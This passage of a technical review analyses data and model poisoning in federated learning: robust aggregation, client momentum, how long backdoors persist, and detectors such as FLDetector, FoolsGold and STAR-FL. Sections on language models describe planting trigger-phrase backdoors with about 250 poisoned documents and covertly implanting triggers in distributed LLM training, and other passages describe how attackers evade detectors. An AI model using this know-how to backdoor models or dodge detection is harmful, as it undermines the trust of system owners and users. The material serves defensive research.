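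In their test on handwritten digits, the attacker wanted the model to read every digit as the next one up. Ten honest clients had 6,000 images each, and 2,000 poisoned images were enough for an effective attack. The attacker generated these images close to the boundaries between classes, where each label has the most influence. The attack worked when the penalty grew with the square of the distance between a client's model and the global one. When the researchers used the plain distance instead, which caps each client's influence much as a geometric median does, the crafted-gradient version of the attack failed.

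### Is Byzantine robustness more than data poisoning requires?

Even if real attackers mostly poison data, designing a defence against clients that can send anything weakens the worst-case guarantee on the training loss by at most a constant factor. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that the earlier lower bound on the excess loss, of order δζ²/μ, holds even when attackers can only poison their data, and that client momentum with a trimmed mean achieves the same order against Byzantine clients. With one bad client in ten, though, the constants make the upper bound more than a hundred times the lower one.

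The analysis assumes smooth losses whose gradient is zero only at a minimum, a limit on heterogeneity, and untargeted attacks. The analysed method raises β toward 1 while lowering the learning rate. The error due to sampling noise then shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds.

The same paper covers datasets that are only partly poisoned. If an unknown fraction b of every client's examples may be corrupt, the unavoidable error gains a term of order bσ²/μ, where σ² measures how much the gradients of a client's good examples differ. Corrupt examples whose gradients fall within that spread can be hard to tell from good ones. Averaging over time does not remove this term, because the same bad examples return in every pass and bias the client's average gradient. In the method that reaches the bound, each client computes a gradient for every example and trims the extreme values before sending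 anything.

The researchers conclude that a few fully poisoned clients do more harm than the same amount of poison spread across all clients, if clients' data differ. Their formula supports this only if ζ² exceeds σ². In the earlier illustration, with σ² = 100 and ζ² = 4, spreading the poison would do more harm.

Crafted updates do have an advantage on data the model has not seen. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, measured how much a trained model can change when a single honest example changes, which limits how well it carries over to new data. They analysed a rule that averages the group of gradients with the smallest spread. When at least a third of the clients misbehave, there are problems on which Byzantine clients cause a larger error on new data than any data poisoning, by a factor of order

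(1−δ)/√(δ(1−2δ))

This is 2 at δ = 1/3 and about 5 at δ = 0.49. In the proof, Byzantine clients watch the honest updates and switch to a completely different vector when one example changes. A poisoned client must choose its dataset before training starts, and its gradients stay within the limits of the loss function. In a simulation with 15 clients, the Byzantine attack was also worse when fewer than a third misbehaved, but the paper doesn't prove that the gap there is more than a constant factor. The analysis doesn't include momentum.

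A server could enforce that restriction with zero-knowledge proofs. These let a client show that its updates follow from a dataset it committed to at the start, without revealing the data. Boudou and colleagues point out that this stops a client from inventing updates, but a client with poisoned data would pass the check.

### When the plain mean does better

The attackers in these theorems can put anything in their datasets. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who can change only the labels, and reaches the surprising conclusion that a plain mean can then be a better defense for the server than a robust aggregator. All clients in its analysis, including the poisoned ones, use client momentum.

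The reason is short. If a fraction δ of the clients are poisoned, the mean over everyone differs from the honest mean by δ times the difference between the poisoned and honest averages. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned client's expected gradient and the common one. Sampling noise aside, the mean is then off by at most δA. A robust aggregator's guarantee depends instead on how far the most unusual honest client lies from the others, ζ_max. Its error limit is at least

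δζ_max/(1−2δ)

for δ up to one third. The mean therefore has the better guarantee whenever A is below ζ_max/(1−2δ). With 10% of the clients poisoned, A may be up to 1.25 times ζ_max, and with 30% up to 2.5 times.

A is unbounded for a Byzantine client, but changing labels can shift a gradient by only a limited amount. Peng and colleagues proved that, for multi-class logistic regression in which each client holds a single class, A is at most of the same order as ζ_max. When A is bounded this way, no practical algorithm can achieve a better order of error than the mean.

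An extreme case shows why robust rules do badly on such data. Suppose ten clients each hold one of ten classes, and each class has one feature that appears in no other class. At zero weights, the model gives every class a probability of 0.1. For the weight linking a class to its own feature, the client with that class sends −0.9, and the other nine send 0. The mean is −0.09, so the model learns the class slowly. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values. Both rules also give 0 for every other weight, so the model never changes, with or without client momentum.

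If one of the ten clients relabels its class, the mean still learns the other nine correctly and gets only the relabelled class wrong.

Peng and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with ten clients, one of them poisoned, and β = 0.9. The poisoned client either replaced each label with a fixed alternative or used the label that was least likely under the current model. The ranking depended on how the researchers divided the data.

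| Division of the data | Digits, many-class logistic regression | CIFAR-10, small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Same mixture at every client | Mean clearly worst, all close to training without an attack | Most rules close to training without an attack |
| Somewhat different mixtures | Two robust rules best | Mean and two robust rules best |
| One class per client | Mean best, all well below training without an attack | Mean best, trimmed mean failed |

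Part of the loss in the last row is unavoidable, because the poisoned client holds all the examples of its class. Even if the server identified and excluded that client, it would have nothing to learn the class from.

The advantage of the mean can be larger in networks without a server, where each client averages only with its neighbours. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that how well robust rules work in these networks depends on the worst local neighbourhood. A client with two neighbours, one of them poisoned, receives a third of its inputs from an attacker, even if only one client in ten is poisoned overall. The guarantees for two of the paper's robust rules fail at exactly one third. The error limit of a suitably weighted mean depends only on the overall share of poisoned clients.

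These findings seem to contradict the earlier ones, but they concern different attackers and different measures of harm.

| Work | What a poisoned client may change | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | All its data | Convex losses, personalised models | Data poisoning can match any converging gradient attack |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | All its data | Smooth losses, limited heterogeneity | Byzantine-robust training has the best possible order of training error |
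| Boudou and colleagues | All its data, chosen in advance | Convex losses, many bad clients | Less harm on new data than from Byzantine clients |
| Peng and colleagues, 2024 | Labels only | Very different data at each client | The mean has the best possible order of error |

The choice between the mean and a robust rule therefore depends on an assumption about A that the server cannot check from the data. If a client made its images ten times as bright, its logistic regression gradients at zero weights would also be about ten times as large, and the mean would not limit them. Limiting the length of each update would restore some protection, but it would also shorten unusual honest updates.

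### Backdoors fade, but sometimes very slowly

Flipped labels contradict the honest clients' data, so honest gradients counteract the poisoned ones and can repair the model once the attackers leave. Consistent with this, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) found in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* that attacks did the most damage when they lasted throughout training or came in its later rounds.

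Honest updates oppose a backdoor much less, because honest data don't contain the trigger. Suppose one weight responds only to the trigger. A poisoned example changes that weight by an amount proportional to 1−q, where q is the probability the model already gives the attacker's label. Honest examples don't change it. If a tenth of the clients are poisoned, averaging across clients slows this weight's growth by a factor of ten but doesn't stop it.

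The poisoned gradient also shrinks as the attack succeeds, and is 50 times smaller at q = 0.99 than at q = 0.5. So a detector that looks for persistent gradients has a clear signal only while the model is learning the backdoor. In this simplified model, a median over clients would block the backdoor completely, because most clients send 0 for the trigger weight. It would also block a feature that only one hospital's patients have, for the same reason.

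The backdoor would also last forever if nothing else acted on that weight, but in a real network the trigger shares parameters with ordinary features, and honest training gradually overwrites the backdoor. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2024) measures how quickly this happens and introduces an attack designed to slow it down. The attack divides a trigger made of small white blocks into four parts and gives each of 14 malicious clients a different combination of one, two or three parts. An earlier attack, DBA, used only the four single parts. Each malicious client sent one update, and the table shows how often the full trigger still worked 120 rounds later.

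| Images | DBA | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 64.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| Traffic signs | 1.0% | 57.8% |

The malicious clients also enlarged their updates so that the backdoor would survive averaging with honest updates. The experiment therefore combines data poisoning with model poisoning. A client that only changed its data would have had much more trouble planting the backdoor in one round.

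Later attacks last longer. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients could take part between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. With no defence, their backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time over 900 rounds later. The attack makes triggered inputs resemble the target class inside the network, so the backdoor conflicts less with honest clients' updates. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a similar result on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, with FLAME as the defence. Its backdoor stayed effective after the malicious clients left at 400 rounds, while those of two older attacks, BadNets and Neurotoxin, gradually declined.

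A backdoor can also stop fading partway. In the experiments in *STAIN-FL* (2026), the backdoor's success rate fell quickly while it was above 40%, then stayed at lower levels for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent case, a sparse attack against plain averaging, the success rate never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack.

The optimizer's memory can't explain such long lifetimes. Even with β = 0.99, momentum shrinks a gradient's weight to about 0.01% of its original value after 900 steps. The backdoor survives in the model's parameters, so shortening or resetting the average after an attack would not remove it.

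### Backdoors from 250 documents

Poisoning can also succeed when poisoned examples are extremely rare. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally.

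The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the attack. Likewise, when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

One possible reason is that clean examples don't push the simplified trigger weight back, so with a fixed learning rate and batch size, its growth depends on the number of poisoned examples the model has seen, not their share of the data. Souly and colleagues also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch. They suspect the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data for the attack to work.

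Rare poisoned documents pose a different problem for temporal averaging than a constant push does. If each training step used two million tokens, the largest model would train for 130,000 steps, and a poisoned document would appear about once every 520 steps. With β = 0.9, one document's contribution to the momentum would decay to almost nothing long before the next document arrived. But momentum would eventually apply each of these isolated gradients in full, so their effects would accumulate in the model's weights. A running median over steps could remove them, along with equally rare honest gradients.

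Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Other work they cite found that some backdoors do survive it, and they regard the question as open.

These experiments show that rarity alone is weak protection against poisoned documents when training simply averages everything. But the training was centralised and had no robust aggregator, so they don't show that 250 documents would be enough to poison a federated model. In a federation, a single client with all 250 might stand out from the others. If 250 clients each held one among 1,000 ordinary documents, each client's data would be 99.9% honest, and a rule that compares whole updates would probably not flag any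 of them.

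## What changes when clients take turns or train locally for longer?

Most guarantees for client momentum assume that every client reports in every round, that the same clients stay Byzantine throughout, and that each client sends one gradient at a time. Federated training on phones rarely meets these conditions. The server receives updates from a small sample of clients, malware may infect a phone one week and be removed the next, and each phone takes many local steps before it reports.

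### Rounds with a Byzantine majority

Suppose 20% of a large population of clients is Byzantine and the server samples ten clients per round. By the binomial formula, attackers outnumber honest clients in 0.64% of rounds. In another 2.6% they make up exactly half the sample, which is also enough to defeat any rule that uses only that round's vectors. A median or Krum can then return whatever the attackers choose, so one such round can undo the progress of many good rounds unless the server limits the norm of its updates.

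A larger sample makes these rounds rarer. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a sufficient size. If the aggregator tolerates a Byzantine share a of the sample, and the operator accepts a probability P that attackers exceed this share at least once in T rounds, the server should sample at least

ln(T/P)/D clients, where D = a ln(a/δ) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−δ))

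The table applies the formula to 1,000 rounds with P = 1%, setting a just below one half.

| Byzantine share of all clients | Clients to sample per round |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25 |
| 20% | 55 |
| 40% | 575 |

The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of T, so longer training increases it only slightly. But the lasting error in the convergence bound grows with a, the share of attackers the aggregator has to tolerate, and a must be larger than δ. Sampling therefore weakens the guarantee even when attackers never reach a majority.

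Client momentum also works less well when clients seldom take part. A phone that joins one round in 100 and uses β = 0.9 sends a weighted average of gradients whose average age is about 900 rounds. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) considers an even harder case, in which each device takes part only once during training. The client then has no past gradients to average, and the server has no record to judge it by.

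### Delayed momentum aggregation

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) keeps attackers in the minority by including absent clients in the aggregation. In its method, DeMoA, the server stores every client's latest momentum vector and applies the robust aggregator to all of them in every round. If two of ten clients are Byzantine, the aggregator always receives two Byzantine vectors out of ten, whichever clients the server sampled.

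Let p be the probability that a client takes part in a round. The stored vectors then change as follows:

absent: mᵢ ← (1 − (1−β)p) mᵢ

present: mᵢ ← (1 − (1−β)p) mᵢ + (1−β) gᵢ

With β = 0.9 and p = 0.1, each stored vector shrinks by 1% every round, and it also gains a tenth of the new gradient in rounds when its client takes part. If the client's gradient is constant, the stored vector settles, on average, at that gradient's full size. Solving the recursion also shows the effect of the delay.

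| | All clients take part, β = 0.9 | One in ten takes part, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise that remains (variance) | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Average age of the gradients | 9 rounds | 99 rounds |
| Variation due to random attendance, for a constant gradient | none | 21% of its length |

DeMoA removes as much sampling noise as ordinary client momentum, but uses gradients that are eleven times as old. Random participation also makes honest clients' vectors differ, even if they all have the same data.

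Otsuka and colleagues considered a simpler rule that leaves an absent client's vector unchanged, but rejected it because, by their calculation, it has a higher variance. That calculation omits a cross term. Under the simpler rule, the variance added by client participation in one round is (1−β)²p(1−p) times the squared distance between the stored vector and the new gradient. This distance is zero once the stored vector has settled at a constant gradient. The simpler rule would therefore be steadier than DeMoA for persistent gradients, but the experiments don't include it.

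For any p, the guarantee for DeMoA has the same lasting term as under full participation, of order cδζ². The vanishing terms depend on pT, the number of rounds in which a typical client takes part, so training needs about ten times as many rounds at p = 0.1. With p = 0.1 and an aggregator constant of c = 10, the proof covers at most 1.9% Byzantine clients at β = 0.9 and 18.5% at β = 0.99, assuming that clients' differences don't grow with the common gradient.

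The main test went slightly beyond that, with two Byzantine clients out of ten. Each client had a 10% chance of joining each training round on CIFAR-10, so the server received updates from one client per round on average, and attackers outnumbered honest participants in about one round in twelve. With centered clipping, DeMoA reached the highest final accuracy in most settings, on both even and uneven data. Methods that aggregated only the sampled clients' vectors collapsed during the first pass over the data. A version of Byz-VR-MARINA adapted to partial participation lasted longer but was less accurate, and it sometimes failed on uneven data.

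Two details weaken this evidence. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the researchers plotted the methods without a cache only up to the first round with a Byzantine majority, so the curves don't show how much harm that round did. They also report momentum settings of 0.9 and 0.99 under the symbol that their algorithm uses for the weight of the newest gradient. If the experiments really gave the newest gradient a weight of 0.9, the momentum had a very short memory, and random attendance would make a constant gradient vary by 65% of its length. That might help explain why DeMoA performed poorly with some aggregators, although attackers never made up more than 20% of the aggregator's inputs.

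Ten clients are also an easy case for a cache. With p = 0.1, there is a 99% chance that a given client has reported within the last 44 rounds. If a phone takes part in one round in 1,000, its stored gradients are about 10,000 rounds old on average at β = 0.9, and the model may have changed completely since then. For a million phones and a network of 11 million parameters, the server would need to store about 44 terabytes. Like any record of individual clients, the cache is incompatible with anonymous or encrypted updates.

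### Attackers who move between clients

If attackers can switch freely between clients in each round, as in the earlier example with 600 clients, a client's past behavior doesn't indicate whether it is honest now. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) study attackers that switch only occasionally in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*.

Long memory then keeps a client's past bad gradients in its momentum, as it did for the hospital that corrected its labels. Suppose an attacker has controlled a client for a long time and fed the reverse of the honest gradient into its momentum. After the attacker leaves, the momentum still points the wrong way for 7 rounds at β = 0.9 and 69 rounds at β = 0.99. During those rounds, the client computes correct gradients but sends harmful vectors.

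An attacker that moves between clients can contaminate the momentum of all of them at once. Suppose it controls a third of the clients, adds a to their gradients, and moves to the next third every ten rounds. With β = 0.99, the poisoned part of each client's momentum eventually stays between 0.30a and 0.37a. A median over clients can't remove a bias they all share, whereas without momentum two thirds of the clients would be clean in every round. Dorfman and colleagues construct an attack that exploits momentum's decay and switches clients in only about √T of T rounds, or roughly 100 in a run of 10,000. The standard theory sets β so that momentum also averages over about √T rounds, which gives the attacker time to reach the other clients before the first ones recover.

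One experiment on handwritten digits used 17 clients, of which 8 were Byzantine and reversed their gradients. A new random set of 8 was chosen every K rounds. Just after a switch, about four of the nine honest clients had been Byzantine in the previous round, so old and new poison together affected about 12 of the 17. With a trimmed mean, momentum at β = 0.99 failed when K was 100, while β = 0.9 still worked well when K was 20. Gradients from before the switch still make up 37% of the average after 100 rounds at β = 0.99, but only 12% after 20 rounds at β = 0.9.

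Their own method, DynaBRO, averages within a round instead of across rounds. The server draws a number J, which is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. Each client computes average gradients over batches of 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J examples. The server aggregates each of the three sets robustly, giving g₀, g′ and g″, and moves the model using

g₀ + 2ᴶ(g″ − g′)

Large values of J are rare, but the factor 2ᴶ exactly offsets their rarity, so on average the differences add up to the result for the largest batch. The server's estimate therefore has nearly as little bias as one from a batch of about T examples, while the average batch size grows only with the logarithm of T. Switches between rounds do no harm because nothing carries over from one round to the next. To handle switches within a round, a filter discards the correction if g″ and g′ are too far apart, and the method keeps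 its rate of convergence with up to about √T such rounds.

On digits, DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable however often the attackers switched. On CIFAR-10, with 25 clients that became Byzantine at random for a fixed time, momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO when about one in ten clients were Byzantine at once, but DynaBRO did much better when a third or more were and attackers sometimes held a majority. The theory assumes that all clients draw from the same data, and Dorfman and colleagues say that applying the method directly to clients with different data gives suboptimal bounds.

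### Clients that take turns

Partial participation also changes how lasting differences between honest clients appear in the updates the server receives. If two clients take turns, a constant difference between them becomes a signal that flips every round, and server momentum damps such signals.

Zaccone, Karimireddy and Masone (2025), in *On the Limits of Momentum in Decentralized and Federated Optimization*, study this case without attackers. One client has the gradient x + ζ and the other x − ζ, so the best shared model is x = 0. With a constant learning rate, the model ends up swinging around 0 with an amplitude of

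ηrζ/(2 − ηr), where r = (1−β)/(1+β)

For ζ = 10 and η = 0.1, the amplitude is 0.53 without momentum and 0.026 with β = 0.9, so momentum helps at a given learning rate. But the amplitude is still proportional to ζ, and removing the oscillation requires a learning rate that shrinks with the length of the run. Zaccone and colleagues prove that, with the learning rate tuned to a run of T rounds, the excess loss is of order ζ²/T² for every fixed β, the same order as without momentum. Lowering the learning rate during training doesn't remove the dependence on ζ either. If the rate falls faster than 1/t, where t is the round, training stalls at a distance from the minimum that depends on ζ and on the starting point.

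Two clients taking turns are the most favourable case, because the server receives updates from both within two rounds. With ten groups in rotation, the slowest oscillation in the updates takes ten rounds, and momentum with β = 0.9 keeps 17% of that oscillation's amplitude. With 100 groups, it keeps 86%. Zaccone and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly among 100 clients and let a tenth of them take part at a time, in a fixed order. Momentum gave no substantial improvement over plain federated averaging in this test.

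When ten groups of clients take turns, a poisoned client adds its push every tenth round. This amounts to a constant push a tenth the size plus a fluctuation, and momentum smooths only the fluctuation. A fixed rotation also keeps the same groups together, so attackers who make up at least half of a group can control its result in every cycle. If the server randomly divides 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, into ten groups, the chance that at least one group is like this is a little under one in four.

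Zaccone and colleagues know of one exception to their negative result, Generalized Heavy-Ball Momentum, which approximates the momentum the server would have if all clients took part. DeMoA's cache has a similar effect. With 20 honest clients, plain averaging and 10% participation, it outperformed ordinary client momentum, probably because each client's data kept influencing the model in rounds when that client did not take part.

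### Local steps as an average

A client that takes E local steps sends the sum of E gradients multiplied by its learning rate, which is already a temporal average apart from its scale. If the gradients barely change during the round, a persistent part grows by a factor of E and independent noise by √E, or 20 and about 4.5 when E = 20. An attacker who adds 0.3σ at every step is then 1.3 standard deviations from the honest mean instead of 0.3, the same as under momentum with β = 0.9. The average restarts each round, so it doesn't include misbehaviour from earlier rounds.

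The lasting differences between clients grow 20-fold as well. The bound of Allouah and colleagues shows this directly. Its lasting term is of order

a(σ²/E + ζ²)

where a is again the Byzantine share that the aggregator tolerates. With σ² = 100 and ζ² = 4, as in the earlier illustration, the bracket falls from 104 to 9 at E = 20, and another 80 steps lower it only to 5. An earlier analysis had found an error that grows with E. The improvement depends on keeping the clients' learning rate small, so that their models stay close together during the round.

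At larger learning rates, each client drifts toward its own best model. In the ten-client example, the client whose best model is 10 starts at x = 0 with a gradient of −10. After twenty steps at a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches 1.8, about 18 times its first step. At a learning rate of 0.1, it reaches 8.8, only about nine times its first step, because its gradient shrinks as it gets closer to 10. The analysis by Zaccone and colleagues contains the same factors, and they conclude that more local steps worsen the dependence on heterogeneity.

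Panda and colleagues warn that long local training moves honest updates further apart, so distance-based rules such as Krum can no longer pick out the poisoned ones. Whether this happens depends on how much the clients' data differ. Suppose the common gradient has length 0.5 and each client's noise has length 1. If all clients have the same data, the noise is twice as long as the common part after one local step but less than half as long after 20. If the clients' gradients also have lasting differences of length 1, the total spread falls only from 2.8 to 2.05 times the common part over the same 20 steps, while the absolute distances grow about fifteen-fold.

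A fixed limit on update length creates another weakness. Toward the end of training, the learning rate is low and honest updates become very short, but an attacker can still send one as long as the limit allows, which Panda and colleagues note may be hundreds of times longer than the others. With 10,000 clients, 2% of them malicious, their attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded on all its chosen images when clients multiplied their gradients by the learning rate before the server clipped them. When the server clipped plain gradients instead, the attack succeeded on 66%, though an adjusted version got back to 100%. Each client held only about five images, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the number of local steps.

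Their defence, SparseFed, clips each update, averages the results and changes only the k parameters with the largest accumulated values. The server saves the rest in a buffer and adds it to the next round's average. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the attack's success to 4.6%, compared with 100% for clipping alone. But because the buffer accumulates values across rounds, random contributions tend to cancel, while small contributions that keep pushing a parameter in the same direction add up until it is among the k largest. Panda and colleagues also tried clipping without server momentum. The attack's success again fell to 4.6%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 53%, because momentum had helped both the model and the attack.

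### Language models trained over the internet

Long local training has become important for language models because it lets distant computers train together over ordinary connections. In DiLoCo, a widely used method, each participant takes many local steps, and the server then applies momentum to the averaged change. No published study appears to have tested poisoning against DiLoCo, but related systems already accept unvetted participants.

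*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. Each client took 30 local steps per round on its assigned share of the training text. For most of the training, the clients drew on the same collection of web text, so their lasting differences were probably much smaller than those between phones or hospitals. Averaging over 30 steps should therefore make poison easier to see.

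Compression works against this. Each client sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits, so two honest clients could send different sets of parameters. Unsent values went into a buffer that kept 95% of its contents each round, so a small constant component could grow to as much as 20 times its size before the client sent it. A validator screened updates by measuring how some of them changed the loss on small batches of text, and it kept a ranking of clients over time. The system also scaled updates relative to their median length so that no single client could dominate. The finished model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size trained in a data centre, but that doesn't show how the screening would handle a deliberate attacker.

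A backdoor might still pass a test based on ordinary text. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one malicious participant in the distributed training of safety-aligned language models could implant a trigger that worked 80% of the time, while detection caught only 7% of cases. Some systems have no server. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers participants who take one or more local steps and exchange small add-on modules with their neighbours. Each participant sees only its neighbours' modules, so it can't use detectors that compare a client with the whole population.

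## What would let a server tell the two apart?

Client momentum with a robust aggregator limits the harm from poisoning without identifying the clients responsible. Detectors try to identify them by scoring each client, then remove or down-weight those with the worst scores. Some detectors compute the scores from clients' past updates, while others use outside information, such as a small dataset that the server trusts.

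### Comparing a client with its own past

*FLDetector* (2022) introduces a detector that predicts each client's next update from its last one. When the model moves from xₜ₋₁ to xₜ, an honest gradient should change by roughly the curvature of the loss times that movement. The predicted update is therefore

gᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + H(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

where H is the server's estimate of the curvature, the same for all clients. A client's score is the distance between the predicted and the received update, averaged over ten rounds. If the scores fall into clearly separate groups, the server removes the group with the higher scores and trains again without it.

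In tests with 28% of clients malicious, FLDetector accurately identified the attackers under several kinds of model poisoning. The attackers recalculated their poisoned updates every round, so each update didn't follow from the last the way honest gradients do. The proof covers only attackers who reverse their gradients, and it assumes that all clients draw from the same data.

In the earlier ten-client example, the tenth client's score is zero whether its data are genuine or poisoned. Its loss has a curvature of 1, and it last sent xₜ₋₁ − 10. The prediction is therefore (xₜ₋₁ − 10) + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) = xₜ − 10, which is what the client sends next.

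Noise can make an attacker look more consistent than an honest client. If each honest update contains fresh noise of length 1, the server's prediction is off by about 1.4, because the old and new updates are both noisy. Averaging over ten rounds doesn't help, since the server averages distances, which can't cancel. An attacker who sends the same vector every round has an error close to zero as long as the model changes slowly. PoisonedFL's fake clients passed FLDetector for this reason. A server could also mistake the noisy honest clients for the inconsistent group.

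An attacker can also wait. In the FLDetector experiments, malicious clients' scores fell back when they paused the attack, as a ten-round average must.

Uneven data cause further errors. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers accurately, and attributed this to differences between the clients' data. Using the same estimate H for every client may be part of the problem. If one hospital's loss has a curvature of 3 and H is 1, each model movement of 0.1 adds 0.2 to that hospital's prediction error, even if the hospital is honest.

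### Comparing clients with one another

An attacker who runs many clients usually gives them all the same aim. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) uses this to detect sybils, which are multiple identities under one attacker's control. Its defence, FoolsGold, adds up each client's updates over all rounds and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. The server takes each client's highest similarity to any other client, s, and computes 1 − s. It divides this by the largest 1 − s among the clients, then applies a function that pushes the result toward 0 or 1 to get the client's weight. If the lowest s is near zero, clients with s above 0.62 get no weight and those below 0.38 get full weight. A correction reduces the penalty for honest clients that resemble a sybil.

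The main test used ten honest clients, each holding one digit, and attackers who labelled images of 1 as 7. With plain averaging, one attacker made the model read 36% of the 1s as 7s, and two attackers raised this to 96%, because they outnumbered the only honest client that held the digit. FoolsGold largely prevented the attack even when 990 sybils faced ten honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, because there was no other attacker for that one to resemble. On network-traffic data, it also penalised an honest client that appeared to be colluding with the attacker.

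Most of these tests compared only the current round's updates. Fung and colleagues used the history in a separate test with very noisy updates, where it stopped attacks that otherwise succeeded. But a longer history has a drawback. The table gives the approximate similarity between two clients' totals when the common gradient has length 0.5 and each client's noise has length 1. The attackers share a poisoned component of length 1, and the honest clients with different data have lasting differences of length 1.

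| Rounds added up | Two honest clients, same data | Two honest clients, different data | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

Update histories make attackers stand out when honest clients have different data. If honest clients have the same data, their histories make them look like sybils too. Client momentum, by contrast, exposes attackers best when honest clients have the same data.

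FoolsGold's rescaling can keep similar honest clients from being down-weighted, as long as the sybils are even more alike. But suppose one client with unusual data joins a group of honest clients that all have the same data. After 100 rounds, the newcomer's similarity to the others is about 0.45, while their similarity to one another is 0.96, so FoolsGold gives the newcomer full weight and the others none. Krum would reject the newcomer, and neither rule checks whether its data are correct.

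### Can a server use both tests?

FLDetector penalises clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, while FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates are similar to each other. Attackers can pass either test with behaviour that fails the other. PoisonedFL's fake clients are consistent enough to pass FLDetector, but they all push in the same direction, which FoolsGold should detect. Fung and colleagues describe sybils that evade FoolsGold by monitoring their similarity to one another, sending poison only when it is below a threshold and noise otherwise. This switching should give them high suspicion scores under FLDetector. With a threshold of 0.01, the attack needs at least ten sybils for each honest client that opposes it.

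*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) combines the two kinds of test. For the similarity test, the server reduces each client's last-layer update to two numbers, sorts the clients into two clusters and flags the cluster whose members are more alike as suspicious. For the consistency test, it keeps an exponential average of each client's updates and computes the cosine similarity between that average and the client's latest update. It then groups the clients by these values and flags the smaller group as suspicious.

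The attackers in most of their tests planted a backdoor by poisoning their data in every third round. A simple calculation shows what the consistency test can pick up. Suppose a client's ordinary update has length 1 and never changes, and poison adds a component of length 1 at right angles to it. With β = 0.9 and no noise, the similarities are:

| Client | Similarity to its own average |
|---|---|
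| Honest, same update every round | 1.00 |
| Poisons every third round, in a poisoned round | 0.91 |
| Poisons every round | 1.00 |
| Honest, rare patients in every third round, when they appear | 0.91 |

The test can detect an attacker who sends poisoned gradients intermittently, but it misses one who never stops, because that attacker looks perfectly consistent. It also gives an honest hospital whose rare cases arrive in bursts the same score as the intermittent attacker.

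STAR-FL adds a sign rule for poisoned updates that pass both tests. For each parameter, the server counts the positive and negative updates. If the counts differ by no more than a threshold of 3 or 4, the server moves the parameter opposite to the average update.

The experiments used 20 clients, six of them malicious, and half of the 20 took part in each round. On CIFAR-100 the attackers poisoned every round and enlarged their updates. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

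| Images | Plain averaging | FoolsGold | STAR-FL | Accuracy, averaging / STAR-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 100% | 39.5% | 3.6% | 92.3% / 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 71.3% | 4.1% | 78.1% / 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52% | 43% | 7% | 59.3% / 53.6% |

STAR-FL clearly stopped these backdoors, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat. It is less certain that the combination of its parts was responsible for stopping them. Tabassum and Wu also tested the parts separately with two malicious clients.

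| Parts in use | Backdoor success, clothing | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity test | 2.0% | 4.6% | 78.2% |
| Consistency test | 1.9% | 6.5% | 78.3% |
| Both tests | 2.6% | 4.2% | 78.0% |
| Sign rule | 1.3% | 4.7% | 75.3% |
| All three | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.6% |

Both datasets have 1,000 test images per class, so on CIFAR-10 the two tests together beat the similarity test alone by four images. On the clothing dataset, the combination did slightly worse than either test alone. In another experiment, the attackers poisoned every round, added noise and used several triggers, and the backdoor still worked only about 4% of the time. The consistency test should have contributed little, so the similarity test or the sign rule probably provided most of the protection.

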